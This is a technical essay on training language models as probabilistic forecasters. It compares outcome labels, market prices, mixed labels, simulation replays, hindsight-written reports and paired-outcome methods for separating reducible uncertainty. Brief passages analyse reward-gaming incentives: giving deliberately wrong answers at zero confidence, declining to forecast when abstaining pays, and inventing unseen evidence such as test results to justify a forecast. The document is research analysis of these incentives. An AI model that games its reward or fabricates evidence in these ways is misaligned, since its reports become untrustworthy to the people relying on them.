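Training on outcomes actually means training on whatever someone recorded as the outcome. Random errors shift a model's target just as they shift a forecaster's best report. If 3% of the records are wrong, the target for the rocket becomes

0.03 + 0.94 × 0.62 = 0.613

A true probability of 99% becomes 96%, and a model that fits these labels perfectly never reports a probability below 3% or above 97%, however strong the evidence.

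The limits of about 9% and 91% that Paleka and colleagues found for a 5% error rate under the log score come from a general formula. If the error rate is η and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best place to cut off extreme forecasts is at

2η / (1 + 2η)

and at the same distance below 1. For a 3% error rate, the limits are 5.7% and 94.3%. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an expected log loss of 0.530, and one who observes these limits gets 0.528. Training would do slightly better still, because a model can learn to shift every forecast by the formula above instead of changing only the extreme ones. That gives 0.527. The differences are small because few questions in this calculation are close to certain.

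Errors in one direction do more damage. Suppose a program resolves questions by searching the news, and it records 5% of successful launches as failures because nobody reported them prominently. The target falls from 0.62 to 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.589. Dropping doubtful cases can also introduce a bias. If the program confirms every success but discards a fifth of the failures for lack of a clear source, the target rises to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 0.67.

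In *Future-as-Label*, a language model resolved the questions, and Turtel and colleagues discarded any it couldn't resolve with high confidence. They treat the remaining labeling errors as noise, which is reasonable only if neither the errors nor the discarded questions are skewed toward "yes" or "no". They also kept forecasts between 0.001 and 0.999, which limited the log-score penalty for a wrong label to 6.9.

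### Questions with a shared cause

Suppose a developer collects 100 questions about different missions that will all use the rocket design from one hidden test. Each mission has a 90% chance of success if the design passed and a 20% chance if it failed, so either about 90 missions will succeed or about 20 will. The model would learn the right credence, 62%, only if about 62 succeeded, and neither result is close to that.

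Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent observations a correlated sample is worth. Here it gives

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2

The 0.5 is the share of the uncertainty that comes from the test result (0.118 out of 0.236). Even a thousand questions about the same design would give only about as much information as two independent questions. Sampling more answers to each question doesn't help, because every answer in a group is scored against the same outcome.

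Real datasets are less extreme, but they often cover short periods. The training forecasts in *Future-as-Label* run from July 2024 to January 2025, a period that includes one US presidential election. A model could learn from that period that one party's candidates tend to do better than the news suggests, even though a single national swing caused all of those results. The test forecasts date from February 2025 onward, so improvement on them is some evidence that the model learned more than the peculiarities of those seven months. Chandak and colleagues drew their questions from nearly two years of news and used at most one per article, though several articles can report the same event.

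### Adding a reward for being right

A yes-or-no question fixes the event that the model has to forecast. An open question, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine, lets the model choose an answer and then give the probability that it is right. If the Brier score is the only reward, the model can name someone absurd, give a probability of 0 and get the maximum reward, which is 0. If it instead gives an honest answer that has a 30% chance of being right, and reports 30%, its expected reward is −0.21.

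Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a reward for correctness. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

For any given answer, c doesn't depend on q, so the model's best report is still its honest confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In the rocket example, the expected reward is 0.384 for "success" with confidence 0.62, compared with 0.144 for "failure" with confidence 0.38.

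More generally, the developer could add a bonus λ to the reward for a right answer and subtract any proper loss. Reporting honest confidence is always optimal, but choosing the most likely answer is optimal only if the bonus is large enough. Damani and colleagues prove that λ must be at least the maximum difference between the loss for a right answer and the loss for a wrong one at the same reported confidence q. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For log loss, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which has no upper limit, so no bonus is always enough.

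The table shows the expected reward for an honest model whose best answer has probability p of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0 under all four rewards.

| Reward | p = 0.05 | p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | −0.048 | −0.210 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.003 | 0.090 |
| Twice correctness and Brier score | 0.053 | 0.390 |
| Correctness and log score | −0.149 | −0.311 |

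With the last of these rewards, a model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer when its best guess is less than about 65% likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without the relevant facts. Training for correctness alone left a calibration gap of 0.37, and a reward that combined correctness with the Brier score reduced it to 0.03. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On kinds of questions the model wasn't trained on, the combined reward reduced the gap from 0.46 to 0.21, so much of the overconfidence remained. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

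Training this way still does little to encourage a model to attempt hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.003, almost the same as giving up. Chandak and colleagues saw this problem when they trained Qwen3-8B to forecast open questions. One of the three rewards they compared, which they call "only Brier score", is the same as Damani and colleagues' combined reward. With it, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a second correctness bonus, which gives the third reward in the table, reduced this to about 4% and raised accuracy without making the Brier score worse. Training on accuracy alone produced such poor confidences that the model would have scored better by reporting 0 confidence every time.

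The choice of questions mattered as much as the reward. Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles, and over 40% of those they first selected contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, and *Curating the Future*, the later conference version, reports the same result. The model improved more from 10,000 fully filtered questions than from 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely improved its answers to open ones, and training only on open questions didn't improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The final model was trained on both types.

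### Training the search as well

Most of these experiments gave the model a fixed set of articles. If none of the articles mentions the rocket's test result, training can't teach the model to do better than answering 0.62. A model that runs its own searches might find the result, and outcome rewards can then reinforce the searches that led to it. On a single launch, an answer that uses the result scores better than the uninformed answer 86% of the time. It scores worse when a rocket that passed its test fails on launch day, or when one that failed its test flies anyway.

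In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to forecast with either news summaries or a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia pages. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web, open pages and look up financial data during training, with filters to remove anything published after the forecast date. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in one pass over 2,113 Polymarket questions. The model made eight attempts at each question, and the reward was 1 minus the Brier score.

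After training, the calibration gap on 265 later questions fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The untrained model submitted a forecast only 79% of the time, while the trained model almost always did. This is probably partly because the reward for failing to submit was 0.55, while an honest forecast receives at least 0.75 on average, even when the model's credence is 50%. If the reward for declining had been 0.80, the model would have learned to skip every question on which its credence was between about 28% and 72%.

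Afifi and colleagues emphasise that the trained model beat every frontier model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). That is a weak result, since forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The test was hard because they kept only questions with market prices between 0.10 and 0.90 and withheld those prices from the models. But the market prices scored 0.189, so better forecasts were possible.

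Searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as the model learning to be disciplined with evidence. Some of the drop may be due to the system's limit of three searches, since the untrained model averaged more than that. It is also unclear whether fewer searches are better when the main obstacle is missing information.

Outcome training seems to work better when the model has research material to read. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models. Predicting the previous tournament's base rate of 18.8% for every question would score 22.3. Afifi and colleagues report that training added about seven points when the model had research material, but only three when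 it didn't. Mantic collected that material before training, so the model learned to use evidence without learning to search for it.

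## Training on estimates of the probability

A launch with a 62% probability of success still gives the model a label of 1 or 0. A developer who wants less noisy labels can train on estimates of the probability instead, such as market prices. In the rocket example, three possible labels all average 0.62 but vary by different amounts: the outcome, the chance of success given the test result, and the fair price after the leak.

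| Label | Possible values | Average | Variance | Launches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 or 0 | 0.62 | 0.236 | about 94 |
| Chance given the test result | 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.118 | about 47 |
| Fair price after the leak | 0.80 or 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.041 | about 16 |
| Fair price with no leak | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows how many separate launches it takes for the average label to have a standard error of 0.05. Squared error and log loss both reward a model for reporting the average label, whatever the labels' variance. All four labels therefore train a model with only the public evidence to report 0.62, but at different speeds. Absolute error would instead train the model to report the median label.

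The table also shows that better-informed labellers produce noisier labels. Traders who have heard a leak move the price away from 0.62, and an engineer who has seen the test result would move it further. A model without access to the result can't predict those movements. For that model, the least noisy label comes from a careful forecaster with the same evidence, who reports 0.62 every time. But the model will also learn any mistake that forecaster makes consistently.

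If the leaked price is 5 points too high on average, the model learns 0.67 no matter how many launches it trains on. Averaging n outcomes gives an expected squared error of 0.236/n, while averaging n of these prices gives 0.041/n + 0.0025. Outcomes therefore become the better label after about 78 launches, or after nearly 500 if the bias is 2 points. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade of variance for bias.

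### Early prices, later prices and outcomes

Lee and colleagues study this trade-off with a model that closely resembles the rocket example. Someone asks in December whether a spacecraft will complete an orbital flight by June. Initial tests take place in February, and the flight follows in March. Let π be the probability that the tests go well, β the probability of a successful flight if they do, and α the probability if they don't. The number they want a forecaster to learn, which they call the "hidden probability", is

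πβ + (1 − π)α

With the rocket's numbers, this is 0.62. The developer can estimate it from the December price, the February price or the outcome.

Their simulation adds errors to the traders' estimates of α, β and π. Some errors recur in every price, and others are redrawn each time. It then averages the early prices, later prices or outcomes of N similar events and measures how far each average is from the hidden probability. The average of early prices is closest when N is small, and the average of outcomes is closest when N is large. In between, the average of later prices is sometimes closest, particularly when traders estimate π badly. The simulation uses invented error sizes to illustrate these cases and doesn't train a language model.

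The rocket example shows why a later price can be a better estimate. Suppose the test hasn't happened yet, and traders always think a pass is 75% likely when the true figure is 60%. They also price a rocket that has passed at 0.95 instead of 0.9. The table gives the expected squared error of each average as an estimate of 0.62.

| Label | Average label | 5 launches | 50 launches | 500 launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
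| Price before the test | 0.76 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0203 |
| Price after the test | 0.65 | 0.028 | 0.0036 | 0.0012 |
| Outcome | 0.62 | 0.047 | 0.0047 | 0.0005 |

Before the test, the price includes both of the traders' mistakes. Afterward, they no longer have to estimate how often rockets pass, because the test results already occur in the right proportion. The only remaining error is about rockets that have passed, and it takes more than 100 launches before the extra noise in outcomes matters less than that error.

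In Lee and colleagues' version, the test happens after the forecast date. Nobody can know its result in December, so the hidden probability is both the chance at that time and the best credence. In the main rocket example, the test is already over, so the chance and the credence differ. A developer then has to decide which one to treat as the hidden probability. Even an early price may reflect a leaked result in this case, and so behave like a later price.

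A model with only the public evidence should still learn to report 0.62. Searching is more useful if the test has already been completed, because only then could a search find the result.

Later prices can also supply labels for questions that haven't resolved. Lee and colleagues suggest using a later price if it is close to 0 or 1 and has moved well away from the early one. That rule can introduce its own bias. If the company publishes the test result, the price becomes 0.9 after a pass or 0.2 after a failure. A developer who keeps only prices within 0.1 of 0 or 1 will keep every rocket that passed and discard every rocket that failed, so the model will learn to report 0.9.

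Where there is no market, they propose using the model's own later forecast as the label, since a forecast made next month can draw on another month of news. This would allow training on loosely worded questions, such as whether vaccines will effectively prevent COVID, but any mistakes in the later forecasts would end up in the labels. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) uses later evidence without retraining. Its agent returns to an unresolved question, looks for what its earlier forecasts missed, and edits written guidance that it uses the next time.

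### Can a model beat the prices it learns from?

Lee and colleagues argue that a model trained only on prices will have difficulty becoming more accurate than those prices. That depends on whether the errors in the prices are independent or shared.

Suppose traders have only the public evidence, and thin trading makes each price 0.10 too high or too low at random. Each price then has an expected Brier score of 0.246. A model trained on many such prices learns their average, 0.62, because the errors cancel out, and its expected score is better, at 0.236.

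The model can do much better if it also has evidence that the traders lack. Suppose it reads the test results, while traders hear only the leak. It then learns to report 0.72 or 0.47, like the engineer graded on the price. Those forecasts are too cautious, but their expected Brier score is 0.168, compared with 0.194 for the prices. Training on outcomes would lower the score to 0.118.

If there is no leak, price training removes this advantage. The price is 0.62 whether the rocket passed or failed, so a model that has read the test report learns to ignore it. Training on more prices won't correct this error, because none of the prices reflects the report. Nor will it correct the error when a whole market overestimates long shots. Lee and colleagues are therefore right about shared errors but too pessimistic about independent ones. They recommend using prices alongside outcomes.

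It's unclear how much independent error the prices of busy markets contain. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested models on live markets and found that none beat the price. Even a blend weighted toward the price did worse than the price alone. A model trained on thousands of prices might do better than these existing models, but the results suggest that there is little room for improvement.

### Arithmetic answers and Polymarket prices

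Levy, in an Oxford thesis from 2025, compared true probabilities with outcomes directly. Real events rarely come with known probabilities, so Levy used school arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. A small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, trained in three ways:

- **True answers.** If the answer was 60, the reward depended on the squared distance from 60.
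- **Coin-flip outcomes.** An answer of 60 became 100 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise, and the reward depended on the distance from that number.
- **Format only.** The model got a reward for laying out its answer correctly, whatever the answer was.

Levy then checked how often the model gave the original answer, which was about 75% of the time after training on true answers and 67.5% after training on format alone. Two runs trained on coin-flip outcomes differed only in their random seed, but one came close to the result for true answers and the other to the result for format alone. Over more runs, the average after 512 examples was about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Training on outcomes therefore usually did no better than training on format alone, which gives no information about the answer.

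This test puts training on outcomes at a disadvantage in several ways. A model that answers 61 instead of 60 gets no credit, though as a forecast 61% would be nearly perfect. Probabilities between 25% and 75% also produce some of the noisiest outcomes. Levy used the version of GRPO that divides rewards by their spread, which does little harm when a question always has the same label, because the model still moves toward that label, but pushes the model toward 0 or 100 when the labels vary randomly.

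In a note added in October 2026, Levy acknowledges that this division weakens the thesis's results on outcomes. The thesis also concludes that true probabilities make training "orders of magnitude faster", but the experiment compared performance after a fixed number of examples and didn't measure how many more examples the outcome-trained model would need to perform as well.

Levy then trained models on the current prices of the 512 Polymarket markets with the highest trading volumes. Each question came with a short news summary from another AI system. The reward was cross-entropy with its sign reversed. Cross-entropy is log loss with the market price in place of the outcome, and lower values are better.

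| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not trained | 0.62 | – |

A trained model with 1.5 billion parameters beat Claude, but Claude did only slightly better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.69. The untrained Qwen models did much worse than that. Much of the improvement from training may have come from no longer giving extreme answers. The larger Qwen models didn't clearly outperform the smallest, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the trained models did.

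The more serious limitation is that Levy measured success against the same kind of price used in training. A model that corrected an error in the market price would therefore score worse. The results show that small models can learn to imitate Polymarket prices from a news summary, but not whether those models forecast events better.

Levy also reports that four of the 512 short summaries contained the current market price or a figure close to it, and calculates that this could have changed the gap between two models by at most 0.039. That calculation spreads the four leaks over all 512 questions, but the validation set had only 128. If all four were in the validation set, the limit would be about 0.16, still less than the trained models' lead of 0.2 to 0.3 over Claude. Levy acknowledges that the training and validation questions came from the same period, so a model could have learned about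 a validation question from the price of a related market.

Levy also tried training on real outcomes, using resolved questions and old Wikipedia pages. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to noisy labels. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have used more questions and different algorithms to train forecasters successfully on outcomes.

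### Mixing prices and outcomes

A developer can train on a weighted average of the price and the outcome, which is less noisy than the outcome alone and less biased than the price alone. If the label is 30% price and 70% outcome, and the public price is 0.62, the label is 0.886 after a success and 0.186 after a failure. It still averages 0.62, but its variance is 0.115, about half that of the outcome alone. If the price is 5 points too high, the model's forecast will be only 1.5 points too high.

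An early mixed method came from Danny Halawi and colleagues in 2024. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method treated a forecast as correct if it was up to 15 points from the market price in the direction of the outcome. With a price of 60% and an outcome of "yes", anything from 60% to 75% counted. This keeps the model near the price while rewarding it for leaning the right way, but it encourages some overconfidence. If the accepted forecasts average the middle of their range, an event with a correct price of 0.80 has an average target of

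0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.725 = 0.845

Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, used a weighted average to forecast whether announced takeovers would go ahead. They worked out the market's probability from the target company's share price. If a buyer offers $50 for shares that would otherwise be worth $30, and they trade at $47, the implied probability of a good result for shareholders is 17/20, or 85%. The label gave the market's probability a weight of 30% when the deal was announced, falling to zero as the deal approached its resolution. They used the share price seven days after the forecast date, to give traders time to absorb the news.

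The model trained on 1,244 deals and forecast another 404. Its Brier score was 0.151, compared with 0.199 for the market's probabilities after recalibration. Training on labels without the market's contribution gave a score of 0.181. The model's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the market's probabilities, so it hadn't simply learned to copy the market.

These Brier scores are weighted. Jajal and colleagues gave failed and successful deals equal total weight, although about 86% of deals ended well for shareholders. Under that weighting, the best report for a deal with an 86% probability of ending well is 50%. They also trained the model on extra copies of failed deals, which pushed its forecasts in the direction that improves this score. The result is useful to an investor who particularly wants to spot failures, but it doesn't establish that the model's probabilities are more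 accurate than the market's.

Jajal and colleagues' training method may also explain part of the benefit of mixed labels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on written reports and probabilities, and learning to write a label is different from minimising squared error. A model trained to write "1" for 62% of launches and "0" for the rest learns to write "1" 62% of the time. They take the median of five answers, generated at a setting that favours the most likely words. With those settings, such a model would report 1 for the rocket more than 99% of the time. Including the market price makes the labels less extreme, so this kind of mistake produces a smaller error.

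*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two kinds of label separate. Its *Beta–Bernoulli calibrator* is a small language model that reads a question and another model's forecast, then outputs a distribution over the event's probability. The distribution's mean is the corrected forecast, and its width is meant to show how uncertain that forecast is. One part of the training loss compares the mean with the outcome, and the other compares the whole distribution with a histogram of human forecasts.

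The histogram is needed because a forecaster can't learn the width of the distribution from outcomes. Someone who is certain that the rocket's chance of success is 0.62 and someone who thinks it is either 0.9 (with 60% probability) or 0.2 (with 40%) both give success an overall probability of 0.62, so the result of a single launch can't favor one view over the other.

Adding human forecasts to the training data did little to improve the forecast itself. With Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.128 using outcomes alone and to 0.125 using both. Across the four models in the main comparison, adding human forecasts improved the score by 0.001 to 0.003, which is within the variation between training runs or close to it. The meaning of the width also depends on the source. Metaculus histograms show disagreement between forecasters. For Polymarket, Dai and colleagues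 used the range of prices over the market's lifetime, so a market whose price moved sharply on new information looks uncertain even if its traders were confident.

A developer without prices can use the observed rate among similar cases. Xu and colleagues list a method that rewards a model for matching how often events happened in similar states. If 13 of 20 launches with similar public records succeeded, the label for each is 0.65 instead of 1 or 0. Averaging makes each label less noisy, but the labels still rest on only 20 outcomes. They also depend on how the developer groups the launches. Grouping by test results changes the labels to 0.9 and 0.2. If the groups ignore a useful clue in the public record, the model learns to ignore it too.

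### Simulated worlds

Researchers could also get probability labels from Freeciv, a strategy game whose saved positions they can replay. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the game as a forecasting test. A program runs a game between computer players to turn 60 and writes a report on each civilization's cities, technology, treasury and recent history. Forecasters read the report and answer questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. The program then continues the game and scores the answers.

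The benchmark currently scores each question against a single continuation, so its labels record outcomes and don't give the events' probabilities. Lee, Merrill and Karger propose running repeated continuations with different random seeds in future work. For an event with a 62% chance, about 94 replays would estimate that chance with a standard error of 0.05, and about 590 would reduce the error to 0.02. That many replays may be feasible because each replay of a game answers every question about it, and the current 4,655 yes-or-no questions come from only 11 games. Many of the questions therefore also share a hidden state.

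Even with enough replays, the label could depend on facts missing from the report, as the rocket's 0.9 or 0.2 does. Training with squared error would still teach the model to give the average label across the games that could have produced the same report.

Lee, Merrill and Karger also use the simulator to test counterfactuals, which can't be observed in real events. They copy a saved game, give one civilization 500 extra gold, and run the altered version to see what happens. Skill at forecasting Freeciv is less certain to carry over to real events. Across 30 models, rankings on the Freeciv questions had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench's real-world statistical questions. Among nine selected models, average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so some did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

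*Bongard* (2026) already trains on labels from branching simulations. It tries every legal action from a starting position and labels each one with a distribution of outcomes. Reporting the true probability optimizes both its reward and the Brier score, so training settles there.

Later training can undo this kind of accuracy. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) starts with a model trained on outcome distributions. On new layouts, this model estimates the probability of a hazard to within 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a truthful judge's choices between pairs of answers moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the listed branches could produce. More comparisons didn't help, because the training objective favoured the distorted probabilities.

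Simulations can also include rare disasters that ordinary questions miss. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of possible values and scored them with a rule that in effect applies the Brier score at every threshold. On the most distant Freeciv questions, more capable models scored worse by this rule but better on the yes-or-no questions. These models predicted that rapid growth would continue and set the top of their range too high. The same happened with simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially and then fell, but not with series that grew linearly before a crash. Training only on yes-or-no questions with ordinary thresholds would do little to correct this error.

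### Reasoning written in hindsight

A label can include an explanation as well as a number. Once a merger has succeeded or failed, Jajal and colleagues have an AI agent write a post-mortem that identifies the early signs that mattered. Another model uses it to write the report that an analyst should have written at the time. Its instructions require citations, allow only facts available on the forecast date, and let it use the post-mortem only to choose among those facts. GPT-4o then learns to produce such reports.

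This seems to help, since the weighted Brier score was worse without the hindsight reports (0.183 instead of 0.151). The trained model's reports also covered about 50% of the issues on a checklist of important risks, up from 21.5% before training. An AI grader found that only 0.1% of the reports' claims lacked support.

Later facts in the training reports can teach the model a bad habit, even though, as Jajal and colleagues point out, they can't inflate the test score because the test deals are different. Suppose the hindsight writer reveals whether a rocket passed its test. The model is then trained on reports in which the analyst states the test result, even though it can't be found in the public evidence. For a new rocket, the model may learn to invent a result, stating a pass 60% of the time and a failure 40% of the time, and then forecast 0.9 or 0.2 to match.

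Those forecasts average 0.62, but their expected Brier score is 0.353, compared with 0.236 for reporting 0.62 every time. Averaging many answers would recover the 0.62, whereas the median of five would be 0.9 about 68% of the time and 0.2 otherwise.

Outcome rewards discourage a model from inventing test results, on average, because invented results lead to worse scores, while imitation doesn't discourage it because the model is trained to reproduce the report. But Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a model on a single outcome may also encourage reasoning that explains the outcome instead of weighing the evidence.

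Some of these inventions are easy to find. Alur and colleagues have a second model check very confident forecasts that proved correct against a list of signs of foreknowledge, such as describing a future event in the past tense or citing news from after the cut-off date. A developer checking hindsight reports would need to include wrong forecasts too, because an invented test result will often lead to a wrong forecast.

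Reports are harder to catch when every fact is genuine but the emphasis comes from the outcome. Suppose the public record mentions that the rocket company changed its valve supplier. The hindsight writer will centre the report on that change if the launch fails because of a valve, but may leave it out if the launch succeeds. Both reports would pass a check of their citations. Li and colleagues note that a checker can test the logic of a mathematical solution, whereas forecasting has no single correct line of reasoning to compare with.

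A developer could test the writer by giving it the same evidence twice, once with a post-mortem of a success and once with a post-mortem of a failure. If one report treats the valve supplier as a serious risk and the other barely mentions it, the difference came from knowing the outcome. A model that has to forecast without that knowledge can't learn which report to write.

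## Telling the reader what is settled and what is still open

However a model learned to say 0.62, the number leaves out something the satellite owner needs to know, which is whether there is anything to find out. Suppose the owner gains $30 million from a successful launch and loses $70 million from a failed one. At a probability p of success, the expected profit in millions is

30p − 70(1 − p) = 100p − 70

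This is positive only above 70%, the owner's threshold from earlier. At 62% it is −8, so an owner who has to decide now should decline.

If the company has already run the test, the owner can ask for the result. There is a 60% chance that the rocket passed, which would make launching worth 90 − 70 = $20 million. If it failed, the owner declines and loses nothing. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 20 = $12 million on average. The leak that is right 80% of the time would be worth $5.6 million.

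If the company won't run the test until next week, the forecast is still 0.62, but nobody has a result to share yet. A third rocket has no hidden fault and can fail only because of accidents on launch day, so there will never be a test result to share.

| What lies behind the 0.62 | Best action | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Test already run | Ask, then launch only after a pass | $12 million, less the cost of asking |
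| Test next week | Wait for it, if the contract allows | $12 million, less the cost of waiting |
| Nothing to find out | Decline | 0 |

Learning a hidden fact can also be useless because it wouldn't change the decision. An owner with a threshold of 10% would launch even after a failed test, and one with a threshold of 95% would decline to launch even after a passed test, so neither has a reason to find out the result.

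### Reporting both parts

A forecaster can give the missing information in a few sentences: "My forecast is 62%. The company has run its test but not published the result. I think there is a 60% chance it passed, and I put success at 90% after a pass and 20% after a failure." The reader can check that the parts give 62% and see what to ask about.

Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, describe a real decision with the same structure. In April 2011 Barack Obama ordered a raid on a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. Obama later called bin Laden's presence "a 55/45 situation", and he also worried that the raid itself would go wrong. If a raid on the right house had an 80% chance of working (an invented figure), the overall probability of success was 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. More surveillance could have moved the 0.55 toward 1 or 0, but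 it couldn't have shown whether a helicopter would break down.

The parts of such a report are harder to grade than the total. If the company eventually publishes its test results, a grader can score the 60% directly, then score the 90% and the 20% on the launches they apply to. If it never does, the grader can score only the 62%. In that case, a forecaster who gave 80% and 35% instead of 90% and 20% would get the same score, because the total would still be 62%. But the owner would value the test result at $6 million instead of $12 million, and might not ask for it.

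### Learning the parts from pairs of outcomes

Single outcomes can't expose that error, but pairs of outcomes can. Suppose two launches depend on the same test and are otherwise independent. Both succeed with probability

0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.502

Two launches with separate tests both succeed with probability 0.62² = 0.384.

| Result | Launches share a test | Launches have separate tests |
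|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.502 | 0.384 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0.236 | 0.471 |
| Both fail | 0.262 | 0.144 |

The 0.118 gap in the first row equals the reducible part of the outsider's expected Brier score. If c is the chance of success given the test result, two launches that share a test both succeed with a probability equal to the average of c², while multiplying the two forecasts gives the square of the average of c. The gap is the difference between these, which is the variance of c, or the average squared distance between c and 0.62. The irreducible part is half the probability that exactly one launch succeeds, which is also in the table.

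Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. The model gets a question with two independent answers. It predicts the first, looks at it, and then predicts the second. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's paper, which only helps a student who doesn't already know the material. On the rocket, seeing one success raises the forecast for the second launch from 0.62 to 0.502/0.62 = 0.81. The reducible part is then

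0.62 × (0.81 − 0.62) = 0.118

For the rocket with nothing to find out, one success wouldn't change the forecast for the next, and the formula would give 0.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on pairs also gives the right variance for the chance. A developer can therefore train it with ordinary log loss, without seeing any test results. The trained model doesn't need a second launch either, because it can compute how its forecast for one launch would change if another had succeeded.

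Pairs help graders as well. If a forecaster reports q for both launches and the outcomes are y₁ and y₂, the average of

(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)

equals the average squared distance between q and the chance, though the grader never observes the chance. Johnson and colleagues use these products to correct models whose own variance estimates are wrong.

The researchers tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each label. People disagree about some blurry pictures, and that disagreement is irreducible, but the model also fails to recognise some pictures that people find easy. A good model should report how far its predicted shares are likely to be from the true ones. In a harder version, the researchers added classes and scrambled the middle of each image.

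| Method | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction, better of two versions | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

On the original images, the calibration error of these estimates was 0.009 and 0.018 for the two pair-prediction models and at least 0.039 for every other method.

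The second row is a problem for anyone who uses disagreement between models to measure uncertainty. Eight models trained on the same public records could all report 0.62 while the test result stays hidden. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that under some kinds of training this disagreement shrinks to zero even though the hidden fact still matters as much as before.

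In another of Johnson and colleagues' experiments, the hidden state is explicit. Expert players cross a frozen lake with one unsafe patch, which they can always see and avoid. A model learns from their routes, but the patch is visible to it only half the time. Plain imitation would teach the model to cross at random when the patch is hidden, because the experts do cross. Johnson and colleagues instead trained it on pairs of routes around the same patch and rejected any route whose probability changed much after the model had been shown it once. In their sample runs, the model crossed the lake when the patch was visible and walked around the lake when it wasn't.

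### What pairs can't supply

Different two-part reports can have the same average of 0.62 and variance of 0.118. One gives a 60% chance that the success probability is 0.9 and a 40% chance that it is 0.2. Another splits evenly between about 0.96 and 0.28. A developer could distinguish them by running three launches per test, since exactly two of the three would succeed 18% of the time in the first case and 13% in the second, but this would take more than a hundred such triples.

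*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea from pairs to any number k of independent labels per case. It guarantees that the model's estimate of irreducible uncertainty matches the true average across the cases where the model makes that prediction. The data required grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power k. Going from pairs to triples raises that factor from 4 to 8 for a yes-or-no question, and from 100 to 1,000 for a question with ten possible answers.

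The more serious obstacle for forecasters is that most events happen once. A developer can ask a second person to label a photograph but can't hold a second Alaska Senate election with the same uncounted ballots. Pairs of outcomes do exist in some cases, such as when several missions use one rocket design or a simulator continues the same saved game twice.

Making up the shortage by pairing launches that merely look alike in the public record would give the wrong answer, because each launch has its own test. Both launches in a pair would succeed 38.4% of the time, so the gap would be zero and the model would learn that there was nothing to find out.

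### Reducible by what?

The developer's choice of pairs also determines which uncertainty counts as reducible, because the method measures the uncertainty due to whatever the two outcomes have in common. Launches that share only a test have a gap of 0.118. If a launch could be repeated exactly in a deterministic world, both copies would always have the same outcome, and the gap would be the full 0.236.

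Critics have made a similar complaint about the whole distinction. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the usual definition: epistemic uncertainty is the reducible part of the total, and aleatoric uncertainty is the rest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticises the split as poorly defined. Young shows with a small example that the usual definition and the usual measure can contradict each other.

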